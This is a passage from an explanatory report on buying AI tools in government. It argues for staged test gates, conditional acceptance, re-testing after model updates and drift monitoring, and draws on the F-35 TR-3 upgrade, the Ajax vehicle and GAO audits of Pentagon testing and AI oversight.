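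Under a warranty, the vendor has to repair the product or refund the buyer if performance falls below an agreed level. AI warranties can lead to disputes over who is at fault, since accuracy can drop because the vendor changed the model or because the agency's letters changed. The agency can often settle these disputes by keeping a fixed set of old test letters that the vendor has never seen. If the score on the old letters falls, the software has got worse. If only the score on new letters falls, the letters have probably changed. A warranty also depends on the vendor's finances, since a start-up that has run out of money can't pay a refund.

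New versions of a model often cost much more, so an agency's right to re-test after an update should affect what it pays. A contract can let the agency keep paying the old price until the new version passes the same test.

The agency can also keep the right to remove an immature component and take a simpler product. GAO recommends this for weapons so that one unready technology doesn't delay everything else. It works for software if the contract prices each part separately, so that removing a part saves money. GSA's maintenance software came with a chatbot that nobody had asked for. If such a chatbot turned out to be unreliable, the agency could remove it and still track repairs.

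### Fixed prices when nobody knows how hard the work is

A fixed price suits work that the agency can define well. Connecting an AI tool to a thirty-year-old records system is rarely that kind of work, because neither the agency nor the vendor knows how hard the job is until somebody tries it.

Suppose the connection will cost the vendor either $2 million or $6 million, with equal probability. A vendor that understands this would expect to lose money on a fixed price below $4 million. One that doesn't, or that badly wants the work, may win with a bid of $2.5 million. If the job then costs $6 million, the vendor has to lose $3.5 million, cut corners, or ask for more money, and an agency that depends on the system will find it hard to refuse. If the agency reimburses costs instead, the bill reflects the actual cost, but the agency pays the whole $6 million and the vendor has little reason to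 hurry.

Dividing the work into two stages is usually better. The agency first pays a small fixed price, perhaps $150,000, for the vendor to spend a few weeks connecting one part of the database and reporting what it finds. The vendor then quotes for the rest, knowing whether it faces the $2 million job or the $6 million one. The agency should own the report so that it can ask other companies to quote too. Otherwise only the first vendor knows how hard the job is, and it can charge more because of that.

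Recent legal changes strengthen the case for short fixed-price stages in defence. Berger and colleagues report that for contracts signed after June 2026, defence contractors must certify their cost data only above $10 million, up from $2 million. Companies that do little traditional defence work are now exempt from the government's rules on which costs it will accept, unless the Pentagon decides otherwise. These changes make it easier to sell to the Pentagon but leave officials with fewer ways to check a contractor's bill.

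The price of each stage should include the cost of running the system as well as building it, because a tool that passes every accuracy test can still be too expensive to keep. Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin told GAO that government buyers often count the cost of training a model and overlook the computing it will need for years afterwards.

### How gates fail

Agencies can keep completing all the paperwork for a gate after it has stopped affecting their decisions. Signs of this usually appear before the purchase fails.

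One warning sign is that pass marks get easier as the test date approaches. GAO found in June 2026 that weapons programmes under cost and schedule pressure have generally reduced quantities, scaled back promised capabilities and accepted deficient systems years late. Relaxing a requirement isn't always wrong, but the users should make that choice, the agency should record the reason, and the price should fall to match. An agency can also refuse to change any pass mark in the last month before a test, when anyone asking for a change probably knows how the test will go.

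Another sign is that production starts before testing ends. This happened with the Army's augmented-reality headsets, thousands of which are going into storage. The software equivalent is buying licences for the whole agency, or moving everybody's records into the new system, while the trial is still running. That makes it hard for the agency to act on a bad result.

A review that no project ever fails is also a bad sign. In GAO's 2006 audit of 52 weapons programmes, only 23% had met even the Pentagon's own standard for mature technology when development began, so most of the others had passed a review without meeting its standard. If each project has a 20% chance of not being ready, the chance that 20 in a row are all ready is about 1%. An agency that has passed 20 in a row probably has reviewers who approve whatever they see, although its managers may instead be holding back weak projects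 until they are ready. The number of postponed reviews should show which explanation is right.

Officials may also cite the money already spent as a reason to continue. GAO argues that continuing to spend on requirements a programme's managers know it can't meet is "throwing good money after bad". The Space Force ended OCX, the GPS control system, in April 2026, after more than 13 years, because it had little confidence that the system could deliver enough in time. The Navy has spent about $3.7 billion since 2015 on modernising seven cruisers, including $1.84 billion on four that it retired before they could deploy.

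The agency should compare the cost of finishing with the value of the finished system, and ignore what it has already spent. If it has spent $6 million and needs $5 million more to finish a system worth $4 million, it should stop. If it needed only $1 million more to finish a system worth $3 million, it should carry on, even though the $7 million total would look bad in an audit.

Many of these failures come from pressure to spend the budget. GAO says that Pentagon officials have an incentive to commit funds quickly so that another programme doesn't get them. A manager who rejects a product because the evidence is weak can therefore lose the money set aside for it. An agency can reduce this pressure by letting the office keep unspent money for another vendor or project. The Pentagon's new portfolio executives can already move money between programmes.

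### A sample gate plan

Suppose a benefits agency receives 200,000 claims a year, of which about 10,000 are urgent, such as those from people about to be evicted. It wants software that flags urgent claims so that staff see them sooner. Staff still make every decision. The agency has $3 million to spend over about two years, and each stage after the first is a priced option. All the figures are invented.

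| Stage | What happens | Maximum cost | Pass mark | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Old claims, six weeks | Three vendors run their tools on 1,000 past claims they have never seen | $150,000 | Flags at least 350 of 400 urgent claims and at most 60 of 600 ordinary ones | The vendor leaves; if all three fail, the purchase ends |
| 2. Shadow use, three months | The best tool reads live claims at one office, and nobody acts on its flags | $350,000 | Flags at least 85% of urgent claims, on average five days before staff reach them | Remove the types of claim it gets wrong and cut the price, or try the runner-up |
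| 3. Live use, six months | Staff at three offices use the flags | $850,000 | Urgent claims wait at least 30% less time than at three similar offices without the tool | The offices go back to the old method |
| 4. Every office, one year | The whole agency uses the tool | $1,650,000, with 15% withheld until the year ends | Repeats the stage 1 result on new claims every quarter and after every model update | Return to the previous version; end the contract if the fault lasts 60 days |

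The agency will have spent 5% of its budget before it has any evidence, 17% by the time staff rely on the tool, and 45% by the time it knows whether claimants are waiting less. Experienced caseworkers from another office decide which test claims are urgent, without seeing the tool's answers. A senior official who does not run the project signs each decision and records the reasons.

The agency needs a tool that finds more than 85% of urgent claims, so it set the first pass mark at 87.5% to allow for chance. A tool that really finds 90% will pass about 19 times in 20, while one that finds only 85% will pass about one time in ten. The limit on false alarms is looser. A tool that only just passed would flag nearly 28,000 claims a year, and fewer than a third would be urgent. The agency can accept this because a false alarm only moves a claim up the queue.

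Stages 2 and 3 compare the tool with what staff already do, the comparison that ended VA's suicide-risk tool. A tool could find 95% of urgent claims and still add nothing if experienced clerks spot the same ones on the same day.

Adding more gates may not make the plan safer, because each gate can also reject a good tool. If a good tool has a 95% chance of passing each of three gates, it has an 86% chance of passing all three, so the agency would reject about one good tool in seven. Allowing one repeat at each gate, on new claims, raises that chance to about 99%. It also nearly doubles a bad tool's chance of passing each gate, so the agency shouldn't allow a third attempt.

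### Frozen requirements and small firms

The usual complaint about gates is that they make an agency decide too early what it wants. Once a pass mark is in the contract, people work towards it even after they learn that it measures the wrong thing. This problem is worse when models improve every few months. The complaint has good support, because GAO explains the Pentagon's slowness in much the same way.

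GAO proposes keeping the reviews but letting the product change between them, as leading companies do when they release a minimum viable product first. Reviewers can then judge whether the current version is useful enough to release, as well as whether to fund the next one. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon's new portfolio executives to develop capabilities in such cycles and lets them change or end those that aren't working. It is too early to say whether this will work, and in July 2026 GAO found that most weapons programmes still hadn't fully planned for a minimum viable product.

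The sample plan can work the same way. If the tool finds eviction cases reliably but misses medical emergencies, the agency can start live use with eviction cases alone. Those claimants get help sooner, and the medical version returns to an earlier gate when it is ready. The agency can also rewrite the pass marks for a later stage, provided it does so before that stage starts and after talking to the caseworkers. The purpose of getting urgent claims to a person faster should stay fixed, and so should the limit on what the agency will spend before it has evidence. OMB's guidance likewise encourages contracts that state the objectives and let the vendor choose the method.

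Gates cause a different problem for small firms, which lose money while they wait for a decision. A company with ten employees might spend $150,000 a month, so if the agency takes three months to decide whether the tool passed stage 2, the company will spend $450,000 waiting, more than the stage was worth. A large competitor can put its staff on other work. An agency that wants small bidders should promise a decision within two weeks, pay for each stage's work whether or not the tool passes, and prepare the test cases itself.

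The government's cost accounting standards are probably a bigger barrier than the tests. Berger and colleagues say companies see them as a significant obstacle to entering defence work. The fiscal 2026 act doubled the threshold for full coverage to $100 million, and the lawyers expect its exemptions to bring in more small firms. Congress cut that burden without reducing the evidence a vendor must give about whether its product works, and an agency can do the same.

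Paying in stages can also help a small company. Few officials would give an unknown firm a $3 million contract, but many would risk $50,000 on a six-week test against two larger rivals. Without that small first stage, the agency would probably pick a company it already knew.

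## Deciding on acceptance when the capability is not yet proven

Gates make it less likely that a product will fall short on delivery, but they can't rule it out. If it does, the agency must decide whether to accept it, which means formally taking delivery. Until then, the vendor still needs the agency's acceptance. Afterwards, the vendor has most of its money, staff have begun to rely on the product, and the agency has little left to bargain with. An agency that hasn't planned for this will often accept the product and trust the vendor to fix it later, as do defence ministries with far more experience.

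### The F-35's TR-3 upgrade

Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a package of new computers, memory, cockpit displays and software for the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the US armed forces and allied countries. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) puts the cost of TR-3 at $1.9 billion. The F-35 needs TR-3 for Block 4, a bigger upgrade that should let the jet carry more weapons, identify targets better and conduct electronic warfare.

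An F-35 with TR-3, a hardware and software upgrade, first flew in January 2023 (Losey 2023, *F-35 undergoes first test flight with TR-3 hardware, software upgrades*). Six months later the Pentagon began refusing new jets with the upgrade because of problems with both the hardware and the software. Lockheed kept building the jets and stored them. By December, Losey (2023) was warning in *New in 2024* that the delay could hurt the Air Force's ability to manage its units worldwide.

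The Pentagon refused new F-35s for a year, by which time up to 110 jets had reportedly gone into storage, according to a March 2026 article in The Aviationist, a military aviation news site. Deliveries resumed in July 2024 with a reduced version of the software. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, explains that the programme made the new jets more stable by disabling some combat functions that older F-35s already had. The F-35 programme office, the armed services and Lockheed agreed to accept jets in that state. General James Hecker, who commanded US Air Forces in Europe, warned that month, "Don't think that the TR-3 problems are over" (Losey, 2024, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*).

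The Pentagon did attach conditions. Pilots could use the upgraded F-35s only for combat training, and the Pentagon withheld $5 million per jet until the jet could fly in combat. By mid-September it had accepted 36 (Losey, 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*), so Lockheed had $180 million at stake.

A year later the number had grown to 158, about a fifth of the 812 F-35s the US services had received. According to DOT&E, none of the 158 was combat-capable. The programme had produced two versions of the TR-3 software for the field but judged both unfit for operational testing, so testers hadn't completed any dedicated operational tests of the new jets.

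The Aviationist argues against reading too much into this, because the public report leaves out classified detail, its figures stop in September 2025, and more than 650 older jets were unaffected. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) appeared while F-35s were flying combat missions, so the Pentagon was adding jets that couldn't yet fight to a fleet that was already in combat.

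Those jets affected the readiness figures. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025, and the share of time they could fly all of them fell from 38% to 25%. Air Force officials blamed the 2025 decline on new jets that arrived unable to fly missions because of software delays, and also on scarce parts and corrosion. The TR-3 upgrade probably explains less than half of the drop since 2021 in the share of time F-35s could fly at least one mission. Even if all 158 jets had counted as unavailable for all of fiscal 2025, the other 654 would have managed only about 55%.

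The pattern has continued into 2026. Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars* reports that the Marines have received jets without radars because a new model is late. The Aviationist explains that the old radar doesn't fit the new jets' internal structure, and that a jet without a radar needs ballast in its nose to stay balanced. Satam (2026), in *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*, reports that a Navy depot finished converting its first older F-35Bs to TR-3 in June. In October the Pentagon and Lockheed agreed on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more F-35s, which still needs approval and money from Congress. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*, reports that Lockheed will spend at least $7 billion of its own money on the programme in return.

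### Paying for punctuality

Lockheed delivered 110 F-35s in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. GAO names TR-3 as the main cause of the 2024 delays.

The Pentagon had been paying its F-35 contractors incentive fees for on-time delivery, which came to hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. The terms let Lockheed deliver a jet up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee. In September 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon rethink the fees. The Pentagon agreed, and said in February 2026 that it would finish its review in September 2026. GAO still lists the recommendation as open. It also found a similar fault in the maintenance contracts, which paid fees for levels of readiness that didn't match what the armed services required.

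Lockheed could earn the fee by delivering a jet sooner, whether or not the jet could fight, but it could collect the withheld $5 million only by finishing the work. An AI contract can avoid these conflicting incentives by paying any punctuality bonus only after the product passes its acceptance test.

### Ajax

Britain's Ministry of Defence ordered 589 Ajax armoured vehicles from General Dynamics. In November 2025 it declared Ajax ready for operational deployment, and soldiers fell ill later that month during an exercise called Titan Storm.

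By the following June the ministry was starting again on a small scale. Lrytas' *Dešimtmetį trunkančios bėdos* (2026), a Lithuanian news report, describes a written answer to Parliament in which Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, set out a staged plan beginning with trials of a limited number of vehicles under strictly controlled conditions. By September the ministry had accepted 227 vehicles, 38.5% of the order, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) in *Βρετανικό τεθωρακισμένο Ajax*, a Greek article that also describes continuing doubts about the vehicle's reliability.

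On 30 November 2026 the ministry published a review led by the engineer Jonathan Simcock, which concluded that the ministry had declared Ajax ready too early. Novinky's Czech report, *Britská obrněná vozidla Ajax dál pronásledují problémy s kvalitou a bezpečností*, adds that the review found quality and safety problems persisting a year later. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026), which gives the most detail on the causes, reports that the review found serious failures in quality, safety and assurance, the checks that should have supported the declaration. The review blamed optimism, poor communication and a failure to listen. Lieutenant General Zac Stenning, who commands the Army's land forces, said "we did not listen well enough." The review found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers.

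The ministry announced another £2.2 billion for Ajax on the same day, taking the total above £8 billion. Thomas (2026), in *British Army’s Ajax cost now exceeds £14m per vehicle*, calculates that this makes it the second most expensive vehicle of its type in Europe. Most of the new money will pay for maintenance and operation, which any vehicle would need, although Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*, presents it as the cost of repairs. The rest covers improvements, such as an automatic track tensioner and better crew comfort, which depend on successful trials. The £2.2 billion is therefore a poor measure of what the early declaration cost.

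Limited training has resumed. Pollard says the pace will now depend on evidence, and General Dynamics has to report to the minister's office every 30 days on its work to improve quality.

The two buyers made different mistakes. The Pentagon accepted jets it knew couldn't fight, restricted their use and held back money. The British ministry told the public, and in effect its own soldiers, that Ajax was ready. An unready product does more harm when it isn't labelled as unready, because its users don't know which precautions to take.

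### Why refusing gets harder

A buyer who refuses a delivery comes under more pressure each month, even if nothing about the product changes. Lockheed builds 156 F-35s a year for all its customers, so each month of refusal could leave up to 13 more jets parked. The Pentagon learned nothing new about the software from those jets. In March 2024, eight months into the halt, it approved full-rate production of the F-35.

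Expiring budgets and public launch dates add to the pressure. Once a minister has announced a launch, refusing the product means admitting a failure in public. Software doesn't sit in a parking lot, but an agency can get into the same position by buying licences for every office and announcing that the service will open in April.

The promise of a fix is usually what makes acceptance seem reasonable in the end. DOT&E's report records how such promises have turned out for the software of older F-35s.

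| Software version | Test versions planned | Test versions needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Still unreleased in September 2025 | No |

In the middle row, the programme released 30R07 in the planned month, but with some of its functions missing. A contract should therefore set a test for a promised fix as well as a deadline, and the buyer should discount the deadline like any other claim about the future.

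The people with the best evidence about a system don't decide whether to accept it. The director of DOT&E describes the job as senior adviser to the defence secretary. The joint team that runs the F-35's operational tests can halt its own testing, as it did in February 2024 when it found severe faults in the 30R08 software, but other officials can still accept jets. An agency's AI evaluators are usually in the same position, since they write a memo and someone else decides whether to accept the software.

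### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

There are also fewer advisers. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to drop any work the law didn't require or that duplicated other offices' work, and to reduce its staff. Military Times reports that the order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. The number of posts had risen to 45 by September.

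In his memorandum, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would improve the forces' lethality, readiness and efficiency. The policy also emphasized speed. In a speech that November, he said the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The reasoning is that troops who wait years for equipment are also in danger, so an untested weapon now may be better than a tested one later.

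GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, which they thought raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though some left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than because of the cuts.

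The gap is widest for the rapid route. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 active efforts on that route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to do more of this work. Rapid-route programmes fall outside the office's formal mandate, so an order to drop work not required by law was likely to affect them most. Staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid tests otherwise required by law. GAO made no recommendations, but it suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

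GAO found a risk from the cuts but didn't identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of them. Earlier failures also happened when the office was fully staffed. The Pentagon spent more than $7 billion on OCX, its GPS control system, mostly before the cuts. But that is more than the cuts are projected to save in 20 years, so they would be a bad bargain if a stronger office could help to stop even one such programme early.

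### Three answers to a delivery

An agency can refuse a product, accept it for restricted use, or accept it but withhold money until the vendor fixes a named fault. It should decide which results would lead to each choice before the product arrives, while nobody is under pressure.

| Answer | When it fits | What the agency pays |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The product fails at something essential, or a failure could hurt people and staff have no way to prevent it | Only for earlier work that passed |
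| Accept for restricted use | Part of the product works, and staff can keep it away from the rest of the job | The price of the part that works |
| Accept, withhold money and set a date for the fix | The product does the whole job, with a fault that staff can work around for a while | The price, less a sum larger than the cost of the fix |

An agency can combine the second and third answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the letter-sorting tool arrives in September. It sorts 84% of ordinary letters correctly, which meets the contract, but only 70% of legal notices. It would miss 600 of the 2,000 notices that arrive each year, and at $20,000 each those would cost about $12 million. The agency therefore accepts the tool for ordinary letters only and completes a one-page record.

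| Line in the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Sorting ordinary letters at four offices |
| Forbidden use | Anything from a court or a law firm, which clerks sort by hand |
| Known fault | Misdirects 30 of 100 legal notices |
| Remedy | No more than one miss in 475 legal notices the vendor has never seen, by 31 January |
| Money withheld | $200,000 |
| Signature | The agency's deputy head, who doesn't run the project |
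| Attachments | The tester's full report and the clerks' own comments |
| Permission lapses | 28 February, unless the deputy head signs again |

The last line matters most because it turns the tool off, rather than leaving it in use, if everyone forgets about the fault. Anyone who wants to keep the tool has to ask for a signature and produce evidence. The line also gives the vendor a stronger reason to fix the fault. If the fix costs $400,000, withholding $200,000 isn't enough on its own. But if the vendor would also lose a year of payments, worth $30,000 a month in profit, it stands to lose $560,000 in total, which is more than the fix costs.

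One extension may be sensible, since honest engineers sometimes miss deadlines. A second should require new test results and approval from a more senior official. Otherwise the agency can grant a series of short extensions, each reasonable on its own, and end up using a faulty product permanently.

Letting the signing official overrule the tester in writing, with the tester's objection attached, is better than giving the tester a veto, as some people would. A veto would have kept the disabled F-35s in storage, and it would stop officials from accepting a known fault to meet a convenient date. But testers don't bear the consequences of delay, so they would probably refuse too much. The users' comments should be attached too, because of what happened with Ajax. If the review is right that nobody deliberately hid the safety concerns, a rule against concealment wouldn't have helped, but a page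 of soldiers' complaints in front of the minister might have.

The agency should publish the permitted use, the known fault and the lapse date, but it can leave out details that would help an attacker. Other offices can then see the limits before they borrow the tool. Nobody at FEMA could do this with its damage-assessment software, because staff left the problems undocumented. Publication also makes it harder to extend the lapse date quietly. DOT&E wrote in one plain sentence that the new F-35s weren't combat-capable, and anyone could read it in the office's annual report.

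### What speaks for accepting early

Pilots and maintenance crews cannot train on a jet in storage. The reduced software let them start learning the new version while engineers worked on the missing functions, and The Aviationist suggests that this may have been the purpose. Crews who already know the aircraft should be able to use the combat-ready software sooner once it arrives.

Early use also reveals faults. The F-35's operational testers spent most of fiscal 2025 flying unfinished versions of 30R08 and wrote 17 fault reports, six of them in the most serious category. An agency that accepts a tool at one office will likewise learn that the tool misreads some postcodes that no trial had included.

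These benefits require only a few copies. Thirty jets would probably have been enough to train the first crews, but the Pentagon accepted 158. Each unfinished copy also adds work after delivery. F-35 officials told GAO that the fleet now contains several configurations, each with its own maintenance practices and spare parts. Software is cheaper to update than an aircraft, but an agency with three versions of an AI tool across ten offices has to test each version, write separate instructions for it and track which offices use it.

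The case for early acceptance is weakest when people will rely on the product for their safety. Soldiers could have tried Ajax in the small, controlled trials that the ministry began in 2026. The ministry would have learned much the same about the vehicle while exposing fewer people, and it would have had no declaration to withdraw.

### Acceptance after every model update

After a vendor replaces the model behind an AI tool, the agency has a product it never accepted. The contract should therefore treat every significant update as a new delivery, to which the agency can give the same three answers.

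Re-testing should cover what used to work as well as what the update changes. Many of the 17 faults in the F-35 software affected functions that had worked in earlier versions, and DOT&E took this as a sign that old functions had not been tested enough after each change. A new version of a language model may likewise write better English but be worse at following the agency's rules for addresses. The agency can run both versions on the same letters for two weeks and look closely at every letter that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

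Model drift can lower accuracy even without an update, for instance when a new tax form or a flood brings in a lot of mail on subjects the tool has rarely handled. To detect drift, the agency has to keep checking a random sample after the tool is delivered.

Suppose staff check 100 letters a week, which takes about ten hours, and the tool normally gets 84 right. If a score of 75 or lower triggers an alarm, there will be a false alarm about once every year and a half. If the tool's true accuracy drops to 74%, the check has about a 63% chance of catching the drop in the first week and a 95% chance of catching it within three weeks. At 100,000 letters a year and $10 for each misdirected letter, the extra errors over three weeks would cost less than $6,000.

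The weekly alarm often misses a slow decline. If accuracy slips to 80%, the alarm goes off in only about one week in eight. The eight-week average works better because it is based on 800 letters. An alarm that goes off when this average falls below 81% would catch the decline about three times in four, with roughly a 1% chance of a false alarm in any eight-week period. An agency needs both the weekly alarm for sudden breaks and the eight-week alarm for drift.

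Staff corrections are another signal, provided that software records them. DOT&E found that F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the jet's mission systems in flight. Pilots under-report these resets, and the maintenance system can't log them automatically, so the reliability figures look better than they should. Clerks who move a misrouted letter to the right tray without reporting it also make a tool look more reliable than it is. An automatic log solves that problem, but corrections may still fall either because the tool has improved or because clerks have stopped checking. The agency can only tell which from the random sample.

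When an alarm goes off, staff need a fallback, such as the previous version of the model. Where the vendor runs the model, the vendor decides how long the old version stays available, so the contract should require notice before a change and a period, perhaps 90 days, when both versions are available. No vendor will keep an old version running for ever, so the final fallback is the manual method. It works only if staff still know how to do it, and an office can keep them in practice by sorting one day's post by hand each month.

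The agency should also decide in advance when to switch the tool off. For the letter sorter, the triggers might be a weekly score of 75 or less, a legal notice that reached the tool by mistake, or an unannounced change of model. Any supervisor on duty should be able to switch it off without asking permission, but only the official who signed the acceptance should be able to switch it back on. An unnecessary shutdown means a day or two of manual sorting, so the agency can tolerate several. But for a tool whose work staff can't do by hand, such as screening millions of transactions a day, the agency needs a second automated system in reserve.

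### Ten Pentagon AI projects

Few figures exist on how often agencies plan for any of this. The best recent ones come from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the armed services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven respondents said somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they hadn't.

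"Don't know" may mean that a colleague has a monitoring plan the respondent hasn't seen, and the seven who said yes were describing an intention. The survey dates from the summer of 2025, although GAO updated its summaries of the projects to March 2026. Ten projects are weak evidence about the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and GAO warns against generalising. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%. Still, the question was basic, and continuous monitoring is one of the main elements of GAO's framework for accountable AI in federal agencies.

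The office that should help these projects had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council for coordinating this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a strategy that calls for an "AI first" force and sets new timelines for development. The Pentagon has agreed to GAO's two recommendations, which are to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

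The Air Force raised a different obstacle in its answer to the survey. It said that companies disclose too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. That makes it hard to predict when a model will fail. An office can still check a hundred of the model's outputs every week, which requires only the outputs and somebody who knows the right answers.
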